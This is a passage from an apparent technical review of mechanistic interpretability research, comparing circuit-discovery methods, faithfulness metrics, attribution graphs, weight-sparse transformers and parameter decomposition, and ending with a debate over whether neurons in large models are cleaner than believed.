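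With the new loss, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than with the obvious approach. Each input activated a particular set of five to seven neurons, and 10 to 12 inputs shared each neuron. To check that these sets identified the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another. The strongest output then matched the second input every time. Every power above 2 that they tried gave a similar solution.

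Because of superposition, all of this network's neurons are polysemantic and it can't be understood one neuron at a time, but the network as a whole has a short description. Once the sets are known, three numbers specify a network whose loss is only 13 percent higher: one weight for the neurons in a set, one for those outside it, and one scale for the output. The difference in loss comes from variations in the weights that the researchers only partly understand.

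*Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* found that a network trained on the universal AND task differed from the theory. It solved the task with a dense circuit, in which every neuron helped compute every output. *Computation in Superposition* studied another toy model, which learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, and found that training reproduced only part of the mechanism the researchers had built by hand.

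The number of layers may explain why the AND circuit was dense. Noise from inactive circuits returns to the active ones only in the second layer, so a network with one computing layer gains little from keeping its circuits apart. In a preliminary experiment, one of the researchers behind *Circuits in Superposition 2* trained one-layer networks with and without noise added to their inputs, to stand in for noise from earlier layers. Each circuit connected to only a few neurons when noise was added, but not otherwise. These networks were still trained with squared error, and two circuits sometimes ended up on exactly the same neurons, which the researcher doesn't count as computation in superposition.

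## How much of the mess comes from the methods used to find circuits?

Part of the mess comes from the methods. The circuit found depends on the procedure as well as the model. Researchers choose what replaces the ablated activations, how to score what remains, how many parts to keep and what counts as a part. Each choice can make the same model look cleaner or messier.

### One circuit, many scores

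Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87 percent, and varied the details of the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
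|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole nodes | Higher |
| Use activations from another input instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Take the average over more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, and others gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges at particular token positions, and the test that best matched this description gave a median score well over 100 percent.

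The last row of the table involves only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90 percent. But the circuit's scores on the two prompts are 75 and 150 percent, which average 112.5 percent.

Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

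Some of these disagreements arise because the choice of ablation changes what the circuit has to do. If the replacement activations come from sentences that also call for a name, they still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must also include the parts of the model that cause it to output a name, and it will look larger. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify the best circuit for a set of prompts without also specifying the ablation.

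A test of Pythia 2.8B shows how much the replacement activations can affect its answers. The task was to identify whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing all the activations with their averages left accuracy at about a third, the level expected from guessing. Replacing them with activations from an athlete in a different sport reduced accuracy to zero, because those activations favored the wrong sport.

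### Size, unit and metric

Most search methods rank a model's parts by importance and keep those above a threshold, so the researcher partly decides how large the circuit will be. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing these methods. To avoid relying on one threshold, it tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size.

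Two scores are calculated from this curve. The area under it rewards a method for finding parts that help the model give the right answer. The area between the curve and perfect faithfulness measures how far the circuits depart from the model, so 0 is the best value. A method that leaves out GPT-2's negative name movers may do well on the first score but not on the second, since those heads contribute to the model's behavior.

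The second score depends heavily on whether the circuit is built from edges or whole nodes. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a method that ranked edges scored 0.03, while the corresponding method for whole nodes scored 0.27. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of nodes includes many connections the task may not need. Source-level evaluation keeps those connections but leaves them out of the count.

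The methods in this comparison use edge attribution patching, or EAP, which estimates the effect of patching each edge from the model's gradients. This takes a few runs of the model, whereas exact patching needs at least one for every edge. A more careful version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the original input and the replacement.

Scores also depend on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method with the best overall results scored 0.00 on arithmetic but 0.22 on hard science questions. Since the method was the same, the difference must come from the model, the questions or how well the method suits them.

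### Repeating the search

Even with fixed settings, the result depends on which prompts the researcher uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much of this variation comes from approximation. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used EAP, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. The approximation added a good deal of noise, but the edges' importance varied across prompts even without it.

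They then repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts at random and allowing repeats. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The overlap was about 0.8 when the prompts were paraphrased or the datasets were newly generated, so the lower figure may exaggerate how much a circuit would change in a new study. Circuits in Llama 3.2 1B varied more than those in GPT-2 small.

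Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the greater-than task in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, two configurations of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Because the circuits differed in size, their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts.

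For indirect object identification, the circuits found by two methods had an overlap of only 0.071, but this is weak evidence about the model. The circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of the prompts, so none of them explained the behaviour. The overlap measure also treats every edge as equally important. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core could exist among edges that vary, as it did in the copying circuits in Pythia.

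Some of the instability can be fixed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, found that two strategies worked particularly well: combining the results of several methods, and filtering out parts whose contributions were unstable.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers need a network whose circuit they already know to check whether a search has found the right one, because scores and overlaps can't show this. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that produces such networks, and the two synthetic circuits that Shi and colleagues tested came from it.

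Even in Tracr models, the choice of ablation can affect which edges count as part of the circuit. One Tracr model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". The edge from its input to its attention head supplies only the position of each letter, which is the same for every string. Zero ablation removes this information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation substitutes activations from another string, which contain the same positions, so the edge appears unnecessary.

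This difference had distorted an earlier comparison by Conmy and colleagues (2023). Their three search methods used or approximated resample ablation, but their list of correct edges was based on zero ablation, so all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues corrected the list and adapted two of the methods to work with edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in one that reverses a list.

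*InterpBench* (2024) provides a more realistic test. It contains 85 transformers trained by gradient descent so that their internal parts follow the circuits of Tracr models. Another transformer, with six layers of four heads each, follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a network of this kind for MIB and measured how often each method ranked a correct edge above an incorrect one. A perfect score is 1, and random ranking would average 0.5. The table compares these scores with the distances for GPT-2 small.

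| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, applied to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit but did best on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples. It also tests edges one at a time, which can poorly predict the effect of removing many together. EAP with average activations did well on the known circuit and badly on GPT-2. The columns measure different things, and the GPT-2 test used activations from other inputs, which favours methods that did the same. Still, good results on a known circuit did not reliably predict good results on a trained language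 model.

Circuits should be easy to find in compiled models and in InterpBench's networks. A compiled model runs one short program, with no other tasks competing for its neurons, and it has no backup heads unless someone writes them into the program. InterpBench's networks have trained weights, but their training pushed them towards a circuit that a person had chosen. Failure on such a network is evidence against a method, but success shows only that the method works when a clean circuit exists. *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model.

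### A tiny share of a large model

A circuit can pass the usual tests and still be too large to read. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduced Edge Pruning, one of the search methods that Chen and colleagues tried, and applied it to CodeLlama-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter coding model, using 32 high-end graphics processors. The resulting circuits left out more than 99.96 percent of the edges.

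Even that sparsity leaves a large circuit, because CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads. Its graph has about 3.9 million edges, counted the same way as the 32,500 in GPT-2 small. Removing 99.96 percent of them leaves about 1,550, whereas the same percentage would leave 13 in GPT-2 small. According to the study, circuits with hundreds of edges remain hard to interpret in full, and even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model reaches its answer.

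### Attribution graphs

One response is to change the parts. Attention heads and MLP blocks do many unrelated jobs, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP blocks with learned features that are easier to describe. This is the method behind the addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has four steps:

1. **Train a transcoder.** A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate the MLP blocks using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In the version used here, a feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Haiku had up to 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.
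2. **Build a replacement model.** The transcoder takes the place of the MLP blocks. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** Error nodes supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, so that the output matches the original exactly. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation at their original values. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and those contributions are the edges.
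4. **Prune the graph.** The researchers remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, then group similar features by hand.

Without pruning, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so this last step largely determines how clean the graph looks. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, meaning roughly that its features accounted for 87 percent of the influence on its important nodes. The default pruning settings left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and stricter settings left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

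The transcoder can also make a computation look simpler than it is. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for a prompt about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter chain is easier to read, but the first graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

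Learned features can also add mess. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, so what looks like one step to a reader appears as several nodes, which vary from prompt to prompt.

To check the graphs, the researchers changed features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with those the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model, the responses were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about the rough course of a computation than about its exact steps.

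A mechanism that researchers already understand makes a useful test, because they can see what a graph leaves out. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses such a test. Ameisen and colleagues also tested induction, using a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph for Haiku showed that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Attention patterns determine this, and the method freezes them, so the graph left out the part of the mechanism that older methods had explained. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War didn't show how the model identified the correct option.

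Error nodes can hide the computation too. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not determine why Haiku refused. Failures like these help explain why Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Back to plain neurons

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and completeness. But Arora and colleagues object that this comparison discarded neurons with low activation instead of applying the same tracing method to all the neurons.

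Their own comparison used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but rewrite a set of activations as a few active features instead of imitating a whole MLP block. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neurons at first needed somewhat more nodes than circuits of these features. The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, which ranks nodes using a linear approximation of the model around each prompt. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Much of the apparent mess in neuron circuits came from measuring the MLP blocks at the wrong point and ranking nodes with a noisy method.

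The edges were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80 percent faithfulness. They say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also traced how Llama names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. Finding this chain of steps therefore did not require learned features, though a person still had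 to choose which tenth of the circuit to describe.

MIB reports a similar result on a different test, finding the part of an activation that holds a particular variable. On easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, researchers swapped the part that seemed to hold the answer. Averaged over layers, the swap had the expected effect 82 percent of the time when they selected ordinary dimensions of the activation and 70 percent when they selected features from a sparse autoencoder.

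In a common test of features, one language model describes a feature from passages where it is active, and the score measures how well the description predicts the feature's activity in other passages. A high average score is weak evidence that a feature belongs to a circuit. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. One possible reason is that text itself has structure. A feature that is active on a single common word, for example, is easy to describe whether or not the network uses it. Changing the feature and observing the model's behaviour is a better test.

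### What better tools have removed

Better tools have removed some of the circuits' excess size. Llama's neuron circuits shrank once researchers measured the MLP blocks at a better point, similar to how the multiplication network became orderly once its numbers were in the right order. Better rankings have also reduced the noise, and combining several searches reduces it further.

But an edge's importance still varied widely between prompts when measured with exact patching. Better estimates cannot remove that variation or stop a model from compensating for an ablated head. Researchers can study one prompt at a time, as they do with attribution graphs, but they then have a separate circuit for each prompt and must work out what the circuits have in common.

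The number of connections is harder to judge, because the 100,000 edges between Llama's neurons could reflect interference or a computation that is spread out. A better choice of parts might still reduce that number. Attribution graphs also don't fully explain attention, and the computation their error nodes stand in for could be clean or messy. A short, readable graph is weak evidence of a clean circuit if it is short because researchers pruned it and grouped its nodes by hand.

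## Can a language model be trained to have clean circuits?

Training a small language model with nearly all of its weights forced to zero can give it much smaller circuits for simple tasks, but this takes a lot of computing power. Comparing such a sparse model with an ordinary dense one also gives better evidence about what makes circuits clean or messy than comparing a toy model with a language model, because the sparse and dense models can learn the same text equally well.

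### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few residual channels, the numbers that make up the residual stream, so the model can't easily spread one feature over many channels.

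The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it has to continue a variable name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, meaning it typically gives the right token a probability of about 86 percent. The search switches nodes on and off, and replaces the activation of each node that is off with its average value (mean ablation).

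The nodes are much smaller than attention heads. Each is either a single neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. These circuits were sufficient for the tasks, since they reached the target loss on their own. They were also necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance.

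The figure of 16 partly reflects how they measured size. They counted edges, but their search removes nodes, so a circuit with a sixteenth of the edges can have more than a sixteenth of the nodes. For example, if ten neurons read from ten channels in a dense model, the circuit has 100 edges. The same nodes in a sparse model might have only 10 or 20.

Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. More training text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. In contrast, longer training made the Clock network tidier.

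### Closing strings and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. It uses the other neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark and raises the logit of the matching one.

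The circuit's four central parts (the two neurons, and the head's key and value) have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

The second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In simplified form, it has 7 nodes and 4 edges:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a detector.
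2. An attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one residual channel, as a measure of nesting depth.
3. Another head acts as a threshold. It responds only if the average is high enough, and then raises the logit of the double bracket.

An average over tokens shrinks as the text gets longer, even if the number of opening brackets stays the same. For example, two opening brackets would give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but 0.01 among 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the complete model would wrongly close a long nested list with a single bracket. It did, and its errors followed the value in the depth channel. The researchers also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These predictions concern the complete model on unusual inputs, so they are stronger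 evidence than a good score for the circuit alone.

The small diagram omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that the search had kept. Together they have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues judged them redundant, removed them by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. They acknowledge that rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked one case by replacing a later layer's contribution to the depth channel with a multiple of the earlier layer's. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution, so most of the contribution was redundant.

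The researchers examined only three circuits this closely, choosing them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The third, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly interpretable. In more complex tasks, features were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

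### Are the small circuits faithful?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories, counting nodes instead of edges. The main result mostly held. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

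Drori then found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. In one nonsense task, the circuit had to complete a phrase such as "when Leo smiled," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes followed it more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

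Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun that matches the first name's gender. The two names always had opposite genders during the search, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent on such sentences.

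Some parts also behaved differently inside the circuit. One head attended to the name in the complete model but spread its attention evenly in the circuit, as the head in GPT-2's three-edge circuit probably does. Layer normalisation helped make these shortcuts possible because it magnifies what remains after an ablation, as it does in self-repair. When Drori fixed the layer normalisation divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. In the discussion of the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition added that a search can choose ablations whose harmful effects cancel each other out.

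These failures apply less to Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, because predictions based on it held in the complete model. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have left about 100 nodes in the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. Drori attributes the failures to the circuit search, not to sparse training, and leaves open whether the difference in size would remain with a stricter search.

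### Interpreting single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the weight may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule could describe when a weight matters across all kinds of text. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to propose 100 rules. One successful rule was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

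To pass, a rule had to apply to at most half of all tokens. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25 percent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each weight's best rule on ten new samples of text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
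|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture and training text. They differ clearly only on new text, where most of the dense model's rules failed. One reason may be that single weights in the dense models rarely had much effect, so there was little to describe.

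Even in the sparse models, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule for when they matter. More weights may be interpretable than this suggests, because the rules covered only nearby tokens and could not easily express a condition such as being inside an open string. But even a reliable rule does not explain what a weight computes.

Single weights can also show distinctions that are not visible in a neuron's activity. One neuron in the code model seemed to detect numbers in general, but its nine nonzero input weights had separate rules, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

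### Rewriting a dense model

Sparse models would be more useful if they helped explain the dense models that people already have. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP block to translate each model's activations into the other's. Training rewarded matching the dense model's predictions even when a run started in one model and finished in the other.

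In a pair of four-layer models, one sparse and one dense, researchers changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to transfer the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that signals a line ending in a colon had a weaker effect. These two cases show that the bridge can transfer a feature between the models, but they don't show that both models process it the same way.

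Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training existing models with a penalty on attention between tokens. They increased the penalty only as far as they could without raising the loss much. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections between tokens and the open model OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent, while their losses rose by about 0.02 and 0.04. On a copying task, the number of heads needed to explain 90 percent of GPT-2's behaviour fell from 61 to 9. Circuits in the two models had up to 97 times fewer edges, though this is again partly because training had already removed nearly all the edges.

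**Sparse weight decomposition** changes how a model's weights are written and needs little or no training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated a dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can rank and ablate these units as they would neurons. When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in models from GPT-2 to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the resulting circuits had fewer edges than circuits made of transcoder features.

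Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors built up from layer to layer. The loss was 3.90 at first, and adjusting the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed over 100 times as much text. The two models' circuits were broadly similar in size on two of four tasks. On the docstring and indirect object tasks, ablating the circuits found in the model trained from the start did little or no harm, so those circuits failed the test of necessity.

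About a third of the weights in this full replacement were still nonzero, so it was much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models. Yan and colleagues also tried exact factorisations of a single matrix into dense parts, and these gave circuits with more edges. They conclude that sparse connections account for the smaller circuits. But each dense unit adds thousands of edges to the count, so comparing circuits by edge count favours sparse units.

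**Parameter decomposition** can be applied to models whose weights aren't sparse. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. There can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms in superposition. A second network learns which pieces are needed for each token, and training pushes down the number of pieces needed. Earlier versions of the method had worked mainly on toy models.

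The method also tests faithfulness with an adversarial optimiser, which searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage, so the decomposition cannot rely on ablations whose harmful effects happen to cancel.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer dense model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. Keeping only those pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss after 12 percent of its training.

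The adversary made a large difference to the size of the circuits:

| Text to complete | Right answer | Pieces without adversary | Pieces with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost" | her | 6 | 150 |
| "< u , v" | > | 14 | 158 |

The six-piece circuit scored very well by the usual standard, giving "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the complete model. But when the adversary chose which of the other pieces to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the 150-piece circuit, it fell only to 0.443. The six pieces could produce the right word, but they didn't include the parts that suppress other predictions.

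The larger circuits may include too much, because a strong enough adversary can combine small amounts of interference from unrelated parts until they change the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strong an adversary a circuit should have to withstand. Their decomposition held up moderately well against 20 steps of adversarial search but broke down at 160. The method may also be hard to scale up. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that in larger models it produces pieces that are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing.

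These results make it harder to compare the sparse and dense models by circuit size. The sparse model closes a string with 12 nodes, while the dense model appears to need 158 pieces to close a bracket. But Gao and colleagues didn't use the adversary, and without it the dense model's circuit has 14 pieces. Much of the apparent gap could therefore come from the difference in testing. The tasks also differ, and so do the units, since one piece can contain thousands of weights.

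### Are dense weights the cause?

Gao and colleagues show that a model with sparse weights can predict code as well as a dense one while using smaller circuits for simple tasks. Predicting code that well therefore doesn't require circuits as large as the dense model's. It is less certain that dense weights themselves make circuits messy, because the sparse models differ in two other ways. Sparsity makes predictions worse at a fixed size, so a sparse model has to be larger to match a dense one, which gives it more neurons and channels to divide among its features. Gao and colleagues also limited the activations, usually keeping only the largest quarter at each point.

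*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) kept the weights dense and limited only the activations. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP block but lets only 8 be active at a time. A language model's descriptions of 100 neurons predicted their activity correctly 87 percent of the time. The figure was 60 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 67 percent for one with the same number of neurons, while guessing would give 50 percent. Extra width therefore helped only a little, and neurons can have clear roles even when the weights are dense.

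The circuits in this model were also small, with a median of 12 neurons for single prompts. Korznikov and colleagues then trained a smaller, ordinary MLP block to imitate a sparse one, and each of its neurons combined the roles of about 150 neurons in the sparse block. This fits the idea that features share neurons when a network has fewer neurons than features, but a network trained to imitate a sparse one may not resemble a network trained on text.

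Ordinary models can have sparse circuits despite their dense weights, at least if researchers count only neurons. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. But counting neurons leaves out the connections between them. Sparse weights directly reduce the number of connections, so they may remove a kind of mess that limiting activations would leave.

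Some evidence suggests that the dense model might contain the same algorithm in a messier form. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, and the tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict tend to be hard for dense models too, about as consistently as between two dense models with different starting weights. But two networks can behave alike and use different algorithms, and different ways of tracking brackets could all fail on long lists. Bridges can't settle the question, because training pushes the two models to correspond. Draye and colleagues describe their penalty as letting a model reorganise its connections, so even a sparse model that starts from a dense one may not preserve the original circuit.

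Sparse models need extra computing power partly because hardware handles scattered weights badly and the training method leaves many neurons unused. The messy circuits in dense models may also be useful, since sharing parts lets a model do more with the same resources, but the extra computing power sparse models need doesn't measure how much dense models gain from them.

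## Are the parts of large models cleaner than researchers believed?

Many neurons in large language models are easier to describe than researchers believed a few years ago. Estimates of how many range from under 2 percent to about 90 percent, mainly because researchers have used different standards for a good description. The new evidence is about individual neurons, and a circuit can be hard to follow even when a person can describe every neuron in it.

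### A conjecture about size

Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes how Olah, who later led the work on *Zoom In*, conjectured that interpretability changes as models improve. In his view, very simple models are easy to interpret because they do simple things. Somewhat better models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to form the right concepts and rely on confused ones instead. With enough capacity, models form crisp abstractions, closer to the ones people use, and become easier to interpret again. Olah also expected interpretability to decline a second time if models surpassed human ability and formed concepts that people lack. If he was right about the first decline, researchers who studied GPT-2 small may have picked a model near the low point of that decline.

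Early evidence from circuits only partly supported this idea. In 2024, Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues traced circuits for indirect object identification and similar tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text and used the same types of attention head. When one head stopped performing its function during training, another began to perform it, and the overall algorithm stayed the same. But larger models tended to have larger circuits, which one wouldn't expect if size alone made circuits cleaner.

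### Two famous examples, read again

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much stronger claim on 15 October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for messy neurons. Some of that evidence was his own, because he helped write *Zoom In*. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

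The first example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google introduced in 2014. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years it was the standard illustration of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes such as a snail's shell lower its activation. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, by the V shape they share.

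People can find something in common between almost any two groups of pictures, so a label like this needs testing on pictures that didn't suggest it. The flames and the pool table are good evidence because they contain neither cats nor cars. The revision also matters, because a neuron that detects cats, cars and other V-shaped things takes longer to describe than a pure V detector, which would respond equally to a cat's face and a drawn V.

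The second example, a circuit, bears more directly on superposition. *Zoom In* identified a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars. Its output went mostly to neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the model was storing "car" across the dog neurons, because dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place and later neurons could recover the car from the combination. Cammarata objects that no later neuron reads this combination, so the model can't be using it to store anything. He also reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by dogs, cars and other objects. It would make sense for a car detector to connect to such neurons, even if they looked like dog detectors to anyone who saw mainly their dog pictures. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that *Zoom In* described.

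### Retraining InceptionV1

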